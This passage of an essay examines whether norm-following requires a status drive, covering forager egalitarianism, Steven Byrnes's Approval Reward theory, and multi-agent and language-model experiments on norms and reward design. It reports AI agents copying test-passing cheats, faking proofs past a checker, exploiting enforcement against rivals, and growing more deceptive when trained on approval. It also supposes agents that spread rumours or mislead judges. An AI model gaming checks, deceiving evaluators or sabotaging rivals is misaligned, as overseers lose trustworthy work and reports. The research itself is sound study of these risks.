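Someone who wants status thus has a good reason to hide it, perhaps even on a questionnaire. *People are less likely to selfishly deceive those who achieved status* points out that good behaviour can also earn status directly, so an ambitious person might cultivate both modesty and honesty. This is a serious objection to relying on self-reports, but a weaker one to relying on the dictator game, where a generous player usually remains anonymous. Even if modesty evolved because it brought esteem, the modest accountant may never think about esteem.

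### Groups that cut hunters down to size

Some societies seem to have very little status striving. Many groups of nomadic foragers have no chiefs, share meat widely and disapprove of anyone who gives orders. These groups have plenty of norms, so if their members really had no desire for rank, they would be strong evidence that norms can survive without it.

The anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who compared dozens of small-scale societies in the 1990s, concluded that people everywhere are inclined to dominate others and also hate being dominated. In an egalitarian group, those who would otherwise be subordinates act together to keep down anyone who tries to rise. They begin with gossip and ridicule. If that fails, they may ignore him, move away without him or, in extreme cases, kill him. Boehm called this a reverse dominance hierarchy, because the group dominates the would-be leader.

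The best-known example comes from the Ju/'hoansi of the Kalahari. In the 1960s the anthropologist Richard Lee bought them the biggest ox he could find for a Christmas feast, and for days people told him it was a bag of bones. He was mortified. The ox turned out to be enormous and delicious, and people explained that they talk this way about their own hunters' kills. A successful hunter is supposed to come home quietly and say he found nothing much, and the others complain about carrying something so thin. One man told Lee that a young man who kills a lot of meat starts to see himself as a chief and everyone else as his inferiors, so they belittle the meat to cool his heart.

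On Boehm's account, customs against seeking status are poor evidence that anyone lacks a status drive, because people don't need a custom to stop something nobody wants to do. Choi and Anderson mention similar precautions among the Navajo and Zuni, who kept people out of authority if they seemed to want it too much.

Differences in prestige also persist where boasting is not allowed. People in a camp may belittle a hunter's meat, but they all know who the good hunters are. In 2016 Christopher von Rueden and Adrian Jaeggi combined results from 33 non-industrial societies and found that men with higher status had more reproductive success, with an average correlation of .19. The link was not detectably weaker among foragers than among farmers or herders. Their measures of status included hunting skill and physical strength, which might help a man raise children even if nobody admired him, so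 the figure may overstate the benefit of prestige itself. But the study gives no reason to think that natural selection stopped favouring status among foragers.

These societies do show that norms can hold without high-ranking people to enforce them. In the short-story experiments, participants thought that only a dominant person could successfully step in to punish someone, but among the Ju/'hoansi, anyone can tease a hunter by joking that his antelope is thin. The jokes also show that training and the people around someone can restrain a desire for status even if it is innate, although perhaps only among people of similar strength. A hunter puts up with the teasing because he will later need other people's meat, and because together they could drive him out.

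## One approval signal as the source of pride, norm-following and status-seeking

Steven Byrnes's theory is that people innately care how others feel about them, and that a single signal, Approval Reward, leads them to want credit, seek prestige, follow norms and feel proud. The Ju/'hoansi, for example, keep a good hunter modest by joking that his antelope is thin. This works only if he cares what they think of him, and in Byrnes's theory the ambition that the jokes restrain grows out of the same drive. Byrnes developed the theory between 2024 and 2026, starting from the question of how a brain could have any social drives at all.

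### How a thought can set off an innate reward

Suppose Jun tells Nadia that Xiu likes her, and she is thrilled. If he had said that Fang liked her, she would have shrugged. Yet the steering subsystem, which issues her rewards, has no innate concept of Xiu or Fang. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Byrnes calls this the symbol grounding problem. Everything Nadia knows about people consists of learned patterns without labels, so the genome can't refer to any of them in advance. Something has to connect a few of these patterns to innate circuits.

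Byrnes's solution has four components:

- **Innate detectors.** Circuits in the brainstem respond to faces, voices and the way people walk. They switch on a signal he calls the "thinking of a conspecific" flag (a conspecific is a member of one's own species).
- **Predictors.** These are the Thought Assessors, through which a learned thought can trigger an innate reaction. Someone who tenses up when she sees a spider will also tense up when a friend says there is one behind her. Likewise, the flag can come on when Nadia merely thinks about Xiu.
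- **Involuntary attention.** If a spider appears while Nadia is daydreaming about a pop star, her attention jumps to the spider, and the predictors learn from what she is now attending to. Otherwise she might learn to tense up at the thought of the pop star.
- **Brief readings of other people's feelings.** One predictor learns from Nadia's own life that when the idea of pleasure is active in her mind, she is usually feeling pleasure. When she looks at Xiu, the flag turns her attention away from her own body for a fraction of a second. If the idea of pleasure is active at that moment, it probably comes from Xiu's smile, so the steering subsystem can treat the pleasure as Xiu's.

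The steering subsystem now has information about whether Xiu, the person Nadia is thinking about, seems to feel good or bad. It still has no access to what Xiu is seeing or thinking. Byrnes therefore expects innate social drives to respond directly only to how other people seem to feel.

### From sympathy to approval

A further circuit turns Xiu's apparent pleasure into a reward for Nadia. Roughly,

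reward = arousal × friendliness × the other person's pleasure.

Arousal here is a brief surge of alertness, which is larger when an encounter feels important. Friendliness is positive for friends and negative for enemies, and pleasure is negative when the other person is suffering. Suppose Nadia's neighbour and her boss both smile at her, and each smile counts as 2 units of pleasure. Her friendliness is 1 towards both, but her arousal is 1 with the neighbour and 3 with the boss. The neighbour's smile is therefore worth 2 × 1 × 1 = 2 to her, and the boss's is worth 2 × 1 × 3 = 6. If she came to see the boss as an enemy (friendliness of −1), the same smile would be worth −6. The formula is simpler than Byrnes's proposal, in which two groups of cells, one for friends and one for enemies, probably inhibit each other.

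The formula seems to describe sympathy and spite, since nothing in it refers to Nadia herself. According to Byrnes, it also produces a wish for approval, because the circuit is most active when another person is thinking about her. Its detectors respond strongly when someone turns to face Nadia, meets her eye or says "hey". Much of her reward therefore depends on how people feel while they are thinking about her, so she learns to want them to feel good about her.

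In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes divides the circuit's rewards into four kinds.

| | The other person is thinking about her | The other person is thinking about something else |
|---|---|---|
| **Friend** | Approval Reward: she wants her friend to feel good about her | Sympathy Reward: she wants her friend to be happy |
| **Enemy** | Provocation Reward: she wants to pick a fight | Schadenfreude Reward: she wants her enemy to suffer |

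Byrnes thinks the kindest people need not be the most eager for praise, even if one circuit produces both sympathy and the desire for approval. Someone who hardly reacts to a voice across the room, but does react to eye contact, will get most of her social reward when people are paying attention to her. She should grow up caring more about approval than about other people's happiness. He predicts that this pattern is typical of people with weak arousal responses, such as thrill-seekers, but he hasn't checked.

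### How much of this is conjecture

Byrnes is very confident about the innate detectors, the predictors, and the division between learning and steering subsystems. He feels "pretty good" about the roles of attention and of brief readings of other people's feelings. The circuit that turns those readings into rewards is much more speculative, and he describes his examples of social drives as "oversimplified at best". Nobody has identified the cells for the flag or for friends and enemies, though he guesses they are in the hypothalamus. A preprint version, *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), still calls the theory a sketch.

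There is also no strong reason to expect a single circuit. Byrnes finds it elegant that one circuit could explain so much, but he acknowledges in *Social drives 1* that there might equally well have been "two or three or seven". The claim that norm-following and prestige-seeking come from the same reward depends on there being only one.

Animal research offers a little support. In experiments Byrnes cites, rats chose the arm of a maze that helped another rat, and freed only the trapped rats they were friendly towards. But he points out that a rat might find another rat's happy squeaks rewarding without reading its feelings. He suggests a more direct test, which is to find the brainstem's face detector, trace its connections, and study each group of cells it leads to as a possible flag.

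### Credit, prestige, norms and pride

If Nadia fixes Xiu's laptop, Xiu feels pleased while thinking about Nadia. Approval Reward therefore teaches Nadia to enjoy helping people. It also teaches her to enjoy getting credit, so she may exaggerate her part in a success or keep quiet about a mistake.

Byrnes explains the desire for prestige with the same approval reward. Some people are delighted whenever a certain colleague walks in, whatever she has just done. If Nadia becomes that colleague, she gets the reward repeatedly. On this account, she wants prestige because she has experienced how good it feels when people are glad to see her, and she needs no separate reward for being above anyone.

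Norm-following works similarly. If Nadia's friends love baggy jeans, they will feel good about her when she wears them. Because arousal scales the reward, she will mostly follow the norms of people who seem important to her. In Byrnes's example, 13-year-olds copy 17-year-olds and ignore 40-year-olds. The same reward could lead someone to start a fashion if she expects her friends to like it.

Pride also requires that a thought can trigger a reward when nobody else is there, which the predictors make possible. Someone may realise an hour after a conversation that a puzzling remark was a compliment, and feel the pleasure then. Nadia can get a faint version of that pleasure by imagining her friends' reaction to her jeans. Byrnes suspects that many people do this thousands of times a day without noticing. When someone important to him praised one of his blog posts, he felt a strong urge to reread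 it, and eventually decided that he was imagining that person enjoying each paragraph.

The audience doesn't have to exist, since people can care how a cartoon character would judge them. Byrnes's theory therefore offers a possible mechanism for Adam Smith's imagined spectator and for the cabinetmaker's pride in a joint nobody will see. It also explains why people sometimes obey a norm in secret. A person sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside may feel anxious despite knowing that the spider can't get out. Similarly, Nadia may feel bad about a lie she knows nobody will discover.

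Byrnes suggests that the circuit might also explain why embarrassed people look away. Eye contact increases arousal, which makes disapproval hurt more, so looking away reduces the pain. On this view, looking away need not be a signal of submission. But this explanation wouldn't account for why people blind from birth slump after a failure.

On this theory, credit-seeking, prestige-seeking, norm-following and pride all come from the same approval signal. Nadia doesn't wear baggy jeans to gain prestige, even if she gains some. Byrnes points out that people sometimes stand up for a principle when they expect everyone around them to scorn them for it. They seem to be choosing pride over prestige, which would be strange if pride were only a means to prestige.

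In his account, dominance comes from a different drive, a "drive to feel feared". Its circuit would work like the one for approval but respond to another person's fear or submission instead of pleasure. Such a drive makes evolutionary sense, because an animal that others submit to gets the first choice of food and mates without fighting. Byrnes notes that his design has a flaw, because Nadia would be rewarded by her friend's fear if a bully threatened them both. He suggests that the circuit might switch off when she is frightened herself.

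### Can the genome specify status?

In an earlier version of *Valence & Liking / Admiring*, Byrnes used the term "status drive" for an innate reward for believing that other people like or admire us. By June 2024 he had renamed it the "drive to feel liked / admired". He had thought that admiration matters most when it comes from people we admire, but in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* he changed this to people who seem important to us. By the end of 2025 he had replaced the drive with Approval Reward, and in a June 2026 note at the top of *Valence & Liking / Admiring* he advises people not to bother reading the post.

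Some of this is only a change of name, since even the original "status drive" rewarded being liked and did not depend on rank. More importantly, Byrnes now thinks that norm-following and the desire for admiration both come directly from the approval signal, whereas he used to explain norm-following as a result of that desire.

He also argues that status is too abstract to be an innate goal. The genome can make use of another person's pleasure because Nadia's steering subsystem already deals with her own pleasure, but it has nothing similar for rank. A boy might want to sit with the popular children at lunch, then dream over dinner of being a film star. An observer would say he is seeking status both times, but he may have no concept that connects the two. Each scene attracts him because he imagines people who are delighted to see him.

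The argument is weaker against a drive that responds to simple cues of rank. If the genome can build a circuit that detects submission, as Byrnes himself proposes, it might also build one that detects voluntary deference, such as when people fall silent to let someone speak. Such a circuit would be close to a status drive even without a concept of status.

The reward from approval does depend on rank, but on the approver's rank rather than Nadia's. Her arousal is higher with people who can change her life, such as her boss, and Byrnes thinks it may be innately higher with tall people.

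### Rival explanations of status-seeking

Kevin Simler and the economist Robin Hanson give prestige a much larger role, as does Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety. On their view, people do many things to gain prestige, and often deceive themselves about this motive because doing so helps them succeed. For example, Nadia may sincerely believe that she volunteers at the food bank to help the hungry, when she is really after admiration.

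Byrnes accepts that people engage in wishful thinking, but doubts that evolution could make them blind to one particular motive. He compares this to editing the code that trains an image classifier to leave it confused about the tyres of one model of car. The code contains nothing about tyres, so there is no line to change. This is a reasonable objection to an innate instinct for self-deception, but Nadia could still seek prestige unknowingly without one. Byrnes also says that people start out ignorant of everything, including why they laugh. If so, she may just not have worked out her motive.

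Jacob Cannell, who also writes about AI and the brain, thinks people learn to want status because it gives them influence. In his view, the brain's main reward is for empowerment, which he defines as the mutual information between a person's actions and what happens next, or how much someone could learn about the outcome from the actions. Suppose Nadia's colleagues always eat at whichever of two cafés she suggests, and she suggests each equally often. Her suggestion then carries one bit of information about where they eat, the most possible with two equally likely outcomes, whereas it would carry none if they ignored her. Cannell argues that children discover how useful and difficult it is to influence people, and come to want status because it is a very good sign of influence.

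Byrnes has two objections to the idea that people learn to want admiration because it is useful. One is that people in the same culture differ greatly in how much they want it, whereas a habit that benefits everyone should be common to all. But admiration may be less useful to a shy programmer than to a politician. His other objection is that people learn to want something only if a reward follows within a second or so, or if they have a later goal consciously in mind. Someone who enjoys a compliment isn't usually planning how to use it. That counts against learning from distant benefits, but less against Cannell's proposal, because his empowerment signal could itself be immediate.

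Byrnes also has to explain why people want prestige on internet forums where they never see anyone's face. If smiles and eye contact produce the reward, it isn't obvious why upvotes from strangers should matter. Byrnes replies that the circuit needs real encounters to get started, but the predictors then extend the reward to situations with a similar meaning. The reply is plausible, since people also fear spiders they have only heard about. But it makes the theory harder to refute, because almost anything people enjoy about prestige has something in common with a smile.

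### How punishment could begin

A reader of Byrnes's work raised a different problem, about enforcing norms. If Nadia's friends value honesty, she can win their approval by being honest. She can also win it by scolding a liar, but only if they already know that people punish what they dislike, and so take the scolding as a sign that she values honesty. In a group where nobody had ever punished anyone, she would gain no approval by being the first to do it. Sympathy for victims could get punishment started when a norm protects people from harm, but people also punish harmless offences, such as wearing the wrong clothes.

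Byrnes replied with a two-step model. Alice wants pizza, her sister Beth wants sushi, and their parents will buy only one. Beth's campaign for sushi threatens to spoil Alice's evening, so Alice begins to see her as an enemy and gets angry. No norm is involved, and Alice isn't trying to impress anyone. After seeing many such quarrels, people learn that someone who gets angry at a behaviour probably dislikes it.

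Anger can then win approval. Suppose Carol admires Doris, who loves baggy jeans. When Ella turns up in skinny jeans, Carol mocks her, expecting Doris to conclude that Carol loves baggy jeans too. The reader found this plausible as long as Byrnes could explain how Beth comes to seem like an enemy, but he hasn't worked that out yet.

In this model, people need anger as well as approval to start enforcing norms. The model is consistent with the three-year-olds who corrected a puppet's harmless mistakes, since by that age most children have seen plenty of people get cross. The people who paid to hide that they had punished someone are harder to explain. If they were punishing to show whose side they were on, they should have wanted others to know. They may have been imagining an approving audience, or they may just have been angry.

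### What would tell the theories apart

If Byrnes is right, a humanlike machine has no status drive for its designer to remove, and keeping Approval Reward so that the machine follows norms will probably make it learn to seek prestige too. On Cannell's view, a machine might learn to seek status even without a reward for status or approval, because influence is useful.

Byrnes's theory and the prestige theory mostly predict the same behaviour, so to tell them apart researchers need unusual cases in which approval, prestige and influence don't all occur together. The table shows how Nadia should feel in each case if she cared about only one of the three.

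| Case | Approval | Prestige | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her friends respect her more after a success, but feel sad when they think of her | Bad | Good | Good only if they follow her lead more |
| Her colleagues love her clowning but no longer look up to her | Good | Bad | Bad if they stop taking her advice |
| People pity her, so they do what she asks | Bad | Bad | Good |
| Her anonymous memo changes a government's policy | Good only if she imagines an audience | Little effect | Good |

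The best test between approval and prestige is a case where Nadia's success makes her friends respect her more but also makes them sad. They must still be her friends, because on Byrnes's theory an enemy's displeasure could be rewarding. Researchers could film several friends watching a recording of her success, have them rate how much they respect her, and then show Nadia the film and the ratings. If she enjoyed the higher ratings just as much when her friends looked miserable as when they looked happy, that would count against Byrnes's theory.

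Byrnes's impression is that most people avoid being pitied even when it would bring them favours, and that sociopaths are an exception. A study confirming this in ordinary people would be evidence that they want more than influence. It wouldn't show whether they want approval or prestige, since being pitied brings neither.

Byrnes's theory also predicts that a drug that dampens brief surges of arousal will weaken sympathy, enjoyment of praise and pride together. Researchers would have to check that it didn't weaken enjoyment of food just as much, because Byrnes thinks arousal may intensify every kind of reward. If the drug reduced enjoyment of praise but left sympathy unchanged, the two would be less likely to share a circuit.

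The most direct evidence against him would be recordings showing that individual cells in the hypothalamus respond whenever an animal rises in rank, even if no other animal shows pleasure, fear or submission. If activating those cells also worked as a reward, the animal would have something very like an innate status drive. Researchers would still need to find out whether humans have the same cells, and whether pride and norm-following depend on them.

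## Artificial agents that learn norms without a reward for status

Programmers can build an artificial agent with no reward for rank and test whether it still learns norms, whereas researchers can rarely record individual cells in a person's hypothalamus. How much such a test proves depends on what the programmers rewarded instead, and on whether they built part of the motive into the rules of the game.

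### Foragers with a pointless taboo

In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues put groups of eight agents in a simulated field with berries of 24 colours. Each berry was worth 4 points. One colour was poisonous, and 100 steps after eating it an agent began to earn only 1 point per berry. The delay made it very hard for agents to learn which colour was poisonous. Agents could also fire a beam at each other, which took 20 points from the shooter and 35 from the target.

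Some groups had no taboo. Others had a taboo on eating the poisonous berry. An agent that ate it appeared to the other agents to change colour, and whoever then hit it with the beam gained 35 points. A third set of groups had this taboo and another on a harmless berry. The table shows who lost points through punishment, and how many.

| Target of the beam | Shooter | Target | Whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
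| An agent that broke a taboo | +15 | −35 | −20 |
| Any other agent | −20 | −35 | −55 |

The offender therefore lost reward, and the punisher gained it. Agents first learned not to shoot those who had broken no rule, then to hunt offenders, and only then to avoid the forbidden berries. Groups without a taboo never learned to avoid the poisonous berries. Groups with the extra, pointless taboo avoided them best, probably because more offences gave them more practice at punishing. These groups also earned more reward than groups with only the useful taboo, but only in the middle stages of training.

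Points were these agents' only reward, so selfish agents can learn to obey and enforce even a pointless rule without caring about rank, approval or belonging. But the forbidden berries and the bounty for enforcing the rule were built into the environment. The experiment therefore doesn't explain why a train passenger would tell a stranger to turn down his videos when she gets no bounty for it.

### Agents that punish as their group does

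In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) removed the bounty and let each group develop its own norm. In one of their two games, agents plant and eat red, green and blue berries. Each colour grows faster the more of the field it covers, so a group does best by planting only one colour. But half the agents get double points for red and half for green, and all of them do better by eating while others plant. Agents can zap each other, and an agent zapped twice in quick succession loses 10 points.

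Every agent has access to a record of who zapped whom and in what circumstances. From this record it trains a classifier, a network that here predicts whether the group would disapprove of what another agent has been doing. On top of its points from the game, the agent then receives:

- a bonus, α, if it zaps someone when the classifier predicts disapproval
- a penalty, β, if it zaps someone when the classifier predicts approval
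- nothing extra if it doesn't zap anyone.

In the main experiments, β was twice α. Neither term compares the agent with others or depends on what others think of it. In Byrnes's example, Carol mocks skinny jeans to please Doris, but these agents would get the same bonus even if nobody noticed. They get no bonus for obeying the norm, and learn to obey it because being zapped lowers their reward.

Groups with this reward were more likely to settle on one colour, and earned more in total even counting the penalties. Some groups settled on blue, which no agent preferred, because they happened to plant it early in training and punished agents that didn't help. The agents developed a norm, obeyed it and enforced it without any reward for status. However, Vinitsky and colleagues built the motive to punish into the reward, so their result shows that such a motive can be enough but doesn't show that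 people have it.

### A reward for reputation

McKee, Hughes and colleagues (2021), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups*, did include a comparison with others. Five agents earn points by picking apples, which grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to clean a river. Each agent's reward is its points plus a term for reputation:

−α × max(*c̄* − *c*, 0) − β × max(*c* − *c̄*, 0)

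Here *c* is how much the agent has cleaned and *c̄* is the group's average. The first part penalises an agent for cleaning less than average, and the second for cleaning more. The researchers set α between 2.4 and 3.0, and β between 0.16 and 0.20.

Suppose α is 2.7, β is 0.18 and the average is 10. An agent that cleans 6 units loses 2.7 × 4 = 10.8, one that cleans 14 loses only 0.18 × 4 = 0.72, and one that cleans exactly 10 loses nothing. The formula describes someone who hates to look lazy and slightly resents doing more than her share. This is at most half of a status drive, because it gives the lowest contributor a reason to catch up but gives nobody a reason to contribute the most.

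When the agents could tell each other apart, they cleaned more, earned more and took turns at the river. The same differences appeared when 120 people played the game, sometimes identifiably and sometimes anonymously. This suggests that people care about their reputations, but not that they have this particular reward. A reward for approval might produce the same pattern, since people can't be grateful to someone they can't identify.

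Some later work also suggests that rewarding the task alone may not be enough. *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (2026) describes agents trained in a game between a pedestrian and a vehicle. Agents with extra rewards for predictability, value alignment and "advantage awareness" coordinated well, while agents with only the task reward did not. The foragers needed no social reward of their own only because their environment rewarded them for punishing.

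### Acting appropriately by completing a pattern

In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) leave reward out of their account of how people decide what to do. They propose that people choose actions much as a language model continues a text, in effect by answering three questions: what kind of situation is this, what kind of person am I, and what does a person like me do in a situation like this?

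In their example, Alice is hungry, likes apples, and sees an apple and a banana. The most likely continuation is that she eats the apple. If she remembers that her friend Bob asked her to save the apple for him, the most likely continuation is that she eats the banana. This process does not add up rewards or calculate how the choice will affect her standing.

Alice learns norms from other people's approval and disapproval, including gossip about people she has never met. At first she may have to recall a rule to follow it. With enough repetition, the rule becomes part of the network that makes her predictions, and she may then follow it even when she is alone. This could explain why so many people waited at a red light on a screen even though nobody would have known if they hadn't.

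The theory also allows for ambition without a status drive, because a role can come with goals such as fame. Someone who sees herself as a rising actress may pursue fame because that is what rising actresses do. A machine that works this way could seek status even if its reward doesn't include status.

Leibo and colleagues accept that reward-based theories can account for the same facts, but prefer their own as simpler. It is simpler partly because it starts with a network that has already learned from a vast amount of human language and already responds to disapproval. Toddlers have had far less to learn from, yet they pressed the button that pleased an experimenter more often when she was watching. Something must make her reaction matter to them, and an innate approval signal is one candidate. Leibo and colleagues also acknowledge that their theory gives no obvious role to dopamine, a brain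 chemical involved in learning from reward.

### Language models that copy a cheat

Language models provide a partial test of the pattern-completion theory, because they first learn by predicting human text. Developers then usually train them further to give answers that human evaluators prefer. This second stage rewards the model for gaining a kind of approval, but the reward does not need to include any measure of the model's rank.

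In recent studies cited by Vaid (2026) in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, language models conformed to a group, and their peers' outcomes affected whether they obeyed rules. Vaid's own 17 experiments gave agents programming problems with one faulty test, which correct code failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass this test. In most of the team experiments, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code, with each submission labelled as accepted or rejected. The table gives results from several experiments, all with the same OpenAI model.

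| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates' work | 7% |
| Only honest work | 4% |
| A cheat, which an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |
| An accepted cheat, and a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| An accepted cheat | 94% |

Several details suggest that fitting in was not the agents' main reason for copying the cheat, although this looks like social pressure. The agents copied an accepted cheat in 72 of 84 cases when the record presented it as their own earlier attempt, compared with all 84 when it came from a teammate. A message from the cheater recommending the cheat made no difference. When agents worked alone, just telling them that code passing the visible tests would be accepted led 30 of 68 to cheat. Vaid suggests that the accepted label acts as permission, and that the copied code also shows agents a method that works.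 Both explanations are closer to informational conformity than to a desire for approval or rank.

Not all models conform, however. Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, where 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. But on a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

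Language models are seriously limited as evidence about status because they learned from text by people who care about it. If people follow norms for status, a model that imitates them will follow norms too, and may also pick up their ambition. Its behaviour shows that an agent can reproduce norm-following without a reward for status, but not that norm-following would have arisen among people who had no interest in status.

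### Norms that no text describes

Researchers can reduce this problem by inventing norms that the models can't have read about. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this with 50 arbitrary rules, such as which door to leave by. A newcomer enters a simulated café or shop where everyone else is already subject to the rule, and a red cross appears on anyone who breaks it. The newcomer receives a reward for the task, minus a fixed penalty each time it gets a cross itself.

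Reinforcement learning agents trained from scratch completed the task without a violation in at most 13 per cent of tests in a familiar layout. Language models, which the researchers prompted rather than trained on this reward, did better, with Claude Opus 5 succeeding in 55 per cent of tests and GPT-5.6 Sol in 44 per cent. When told the rule, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 91 per cent, so its main difficulty was learning the rule, not following it.

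The models learned mostly from their own violations, less from seeing others get a cross, and hardly at all from watching others behave correctly. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly concluded that it had to keep its distance from members of another group. It saw other agents break this rule 173 times without a penalty, and dropped the rule only when it got a cross itself. Most people who played the game said they had relied on watching others, or equally on that and their own mistakes.

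A model can't recall an arbitrary rule from its training, but it may still have learned from human text to avoid disapproval. To remove that influence, researchers would need agents that had never learned from people, and the agents of that kind in this experiment did badly.

### Enforcement, and agents that don't mind it

Language models sometimes enforce rules without any obvious reward for doing so. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents that shared a library of mathematical proofs. One found a way to make the checker accept fake proofs, and the trick spread through the library. According to the technology site tbreak, about 24 per cent of the agents acted as whistleblowers, auditing the fakes, warning others and filing complaints, but they had no way to stop the cheats. These models had learned from human text, which contains many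 examples of whistleblowing.

Punishment works only on an agent that has a reason to avoid it. In one study from *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026), a language-model agent in a simulated society received 54 of the 57 sanctions and kept offending. It had been instructed to create conflict, and in its written reasoning it treated being reported as more conflict. Punishing a person who enjoys being notorious has the same problem.

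Agents can also use enforcement against their rivals. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) found that misaligned language-model agents exploited simple enforcement systems to gain a competitive advantage, without being trained or prompted to do so. Dominant preschoolers may likewise use rules to get their own way. An agent competing for limited rewards can have reasons to hold its rivals back even if it isn't rewarded for rank itself.

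### When the sanctions stop

In the experiments with foragers and berry planters, agents obeyed because they lost reward when they were punished for disobeying. If the foragers kept learning after their beams stopped working, no penalty would reinforce their avoidance of the harmless berry. They might avoid it for a while out of habit, especially with 23 other kinds to eat, but the taboo would probably fade.

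A related problem arose in the berry planters' other game, which involved cleaning up pollution. The researchers normally stopped training each classifier after a fixed time. When they let the training continue, the group's earnings rose sharply and then fell. One explanation they suggest is that once a behaviour became rare, the classifiers stopped classifying it as forbidden, so it came back.

*Superintelligence and Law* (2026) discusses AI agents with an "internal point of view" towards law, which would in theory obey it even without sanctions and respect its spirit as well as its letter. The pattern-completion theory similarly predicts that an agent will keep following a rule without sanctions if it has practised the rule often enough. To test this, researchers could let agents learn a norm, then remove every sanction, reward the agents for breaking the norm and keep training them. An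 agent that followed the norm only from fear of punishment should soon give it up.

Shame would need more than lasting obedience. The foragers that broke a taboo couldn't see that they had changed colour, so they couldn't know how they looked to the others. Researchers could show them the mark and let them give up points to hide it. Agents would learn to do this to avoid punishment. It would be more interesting if they kept doing it after many rounds in which the mark hadn't lost them any points. Even that might only mean that they disliked the mark, so the researchers would also need to check whether they gave up fewer points when nobody was there to see it. An agent whose only reward is points has no reason to keep hiding a mark that no longer attracts punishment, or to be proud of passing up a forbidden berry when it is alone.

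## Rewarding approval, or approval relative to others

The simulated foragers and berry planters obeyed norms only to avoid punishment. A designer who wants a machine to care what people think of it could reward approval instead, as Byrnes believes the human brain does. She would then have to decide whether to reward all the approval the machine receives or only the amount beyond what others receive.

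### Two formulas

If *a* is the approval that an agent receives, the two signals are:

absolute reward = *a*

relative reward = *a* − (the average approval that the other agents receive)

Suppose three agents write reports for the same readers. The first receives 6 units of approval, and the others receive 4 and 8. The first agent's absolute reward is 6, and its relative reward is 0 because the others also average 6. It then spreads a rumour that the agent with 8 invents its figures, and that agent's approval falls to 2. The others now average 3, so the first agent's relative reward rises to 3, although its reports are no better and its absolute reward is still 6. To gain the same 3 units of relative reward honestly, it would have had to raise its own approval from 6 to 9.

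Relative rewards always add up to zero across the group. Before the rumour, they were 0, −3 and 3. Even if the readers became twice as pleased with everybody, the total would still be zero, so the agents could never all have positive rewards. A relative reward is close to a status drive, since it depends on how the agent compares with others. However, the incentive to attack one rival shrinks in a large group. Among 101 agents, an agent that took 6 units from the leader would raise its own relative reward by only 0.06.

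In *The Dark Side of Competition for Status*, Charness, Masclet and Villeval (2013) had participants in groups of three decode numbers into letters for a fixed wage of one euro per two-minute round. People worked harder when they could see how they ranked. Some also paid to reduce their co-workers' scores or to buy points for themselves, although a higher rank earned them nothing. Those who reduced others' scores may simply have enjoyed doing damage, as people sometimes do in other experiments, but that doesn't explain why people bought points for themselves, which lowered nobody else's score.

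### When praise is scarce

With an absolute reward, the agent gains nothing from the leader's disgrace unless some of the leader's praise passes to it. That can happen if praise is scarce. Suppose a judge has ten units of praise to share among three agents. If one agent gets *a*, the other two share 10 − *a*, so its relative reward is

*a* − (10 − *a*)/2 = 1.5*a* − 5.

The relative reward rises whenever *a* rises, so both rewards favour the same outcomes. An agent with an absolute reward would have as much reason to discredit its rivals as one with a relative reward.

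The judge can also make approval relative without the designer intending it. A teacher who marks on a curve gives a pupil a lower mark when the other pupils improve. If a machine's reward is a mark given this way, the reward formula contains no comparison, but the machine still gets more reward when others do worse. So the designer has to check how the judges give approval, as well as the code that turns approval into reward.

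Either signal also gives the agent a reason to mislead the judges. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small language models write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts, always with instructions to be truthful. Another language model played twenty people who each chose between two messages on the same subject, and El and Zou trained the writers on whichever message the majority preferred. Another model then checked the messages for deception and other harms, which became more common in 18 of 20 comparisons with the untrained writers. In one comparison, the share of one writer's social media posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent. The two exceptions were for the other writer's social media posts, which became more accurate.

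Only one message could win each time, so approval was scarce. But El and Zou didn't train any writers on approval that every message could earn, and a lie that wins a contest would probably also earn a higher mark out of ten. The timing of approval matters too. Byrnes expects a machine that wants people's immediate approval to tell them what they want to hear, and one that wants their eventual approval to brainwash them.

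### Three remedies

The designer could make the reward level off. If it stops rising at 3 units of approval, an agent with 6 has no immediate reason to take praise away from others. A judge with 10 units could then fully satisfy three agents, compared with two if the ceiling were 5. An agent below the ceiling is as competitive as before, and one above it may still try to secure future approval, such as by making the judge depend on it. A low ceiling also gives a good agent little reason to improve.

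Alternatively, judges could score each piece of work against a fixed standard, as the old joiner did when he grunted at every apprentice's good joint. Agents would then no longer compete for praise itself, but they could still compete for what praise brings. If a company keeps only its best-rated agent running, and an agent can earn approval only while it is running, other agents' good work again threatens its chance of earning more. Praising all good work also does nothing to protect the judges from deception.

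A third remedy is to reward the agent for what it adds to the whole group. *Adaptive reinforcement learning of multi-agent ethically-aligned behaviours* (2023) describes a "difference reward", which is the group's result minus what it would have been without the agent. In the example of the three report writers, the total approval was 18. If the other two would have received the same 12 units without the agent, its difference reward was 6. The rumour about the leader cut the total to 12, so it would have cut this reward to 0.

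| Signal | Before the rumour | After the rumour |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | 6 | 6 |
| Relative | 0 | 3 |
| Difference | 6 | 0 |

This penalizes sabotage, but somebody has to estimate what would have happened without the agent. The agent could also gain reward by tricking the judges into approving of everybody.

### Why a baseline is not a rival

Developers who train language models often subtract an average from each reward, which looks like rewarding a model for beating others. Usually it isn't. In policy-gradient training, a model produces an answer, receives a score, and changes its settings so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Each change is proportional to

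(*R* − *b*) × ∇log π(*y*).

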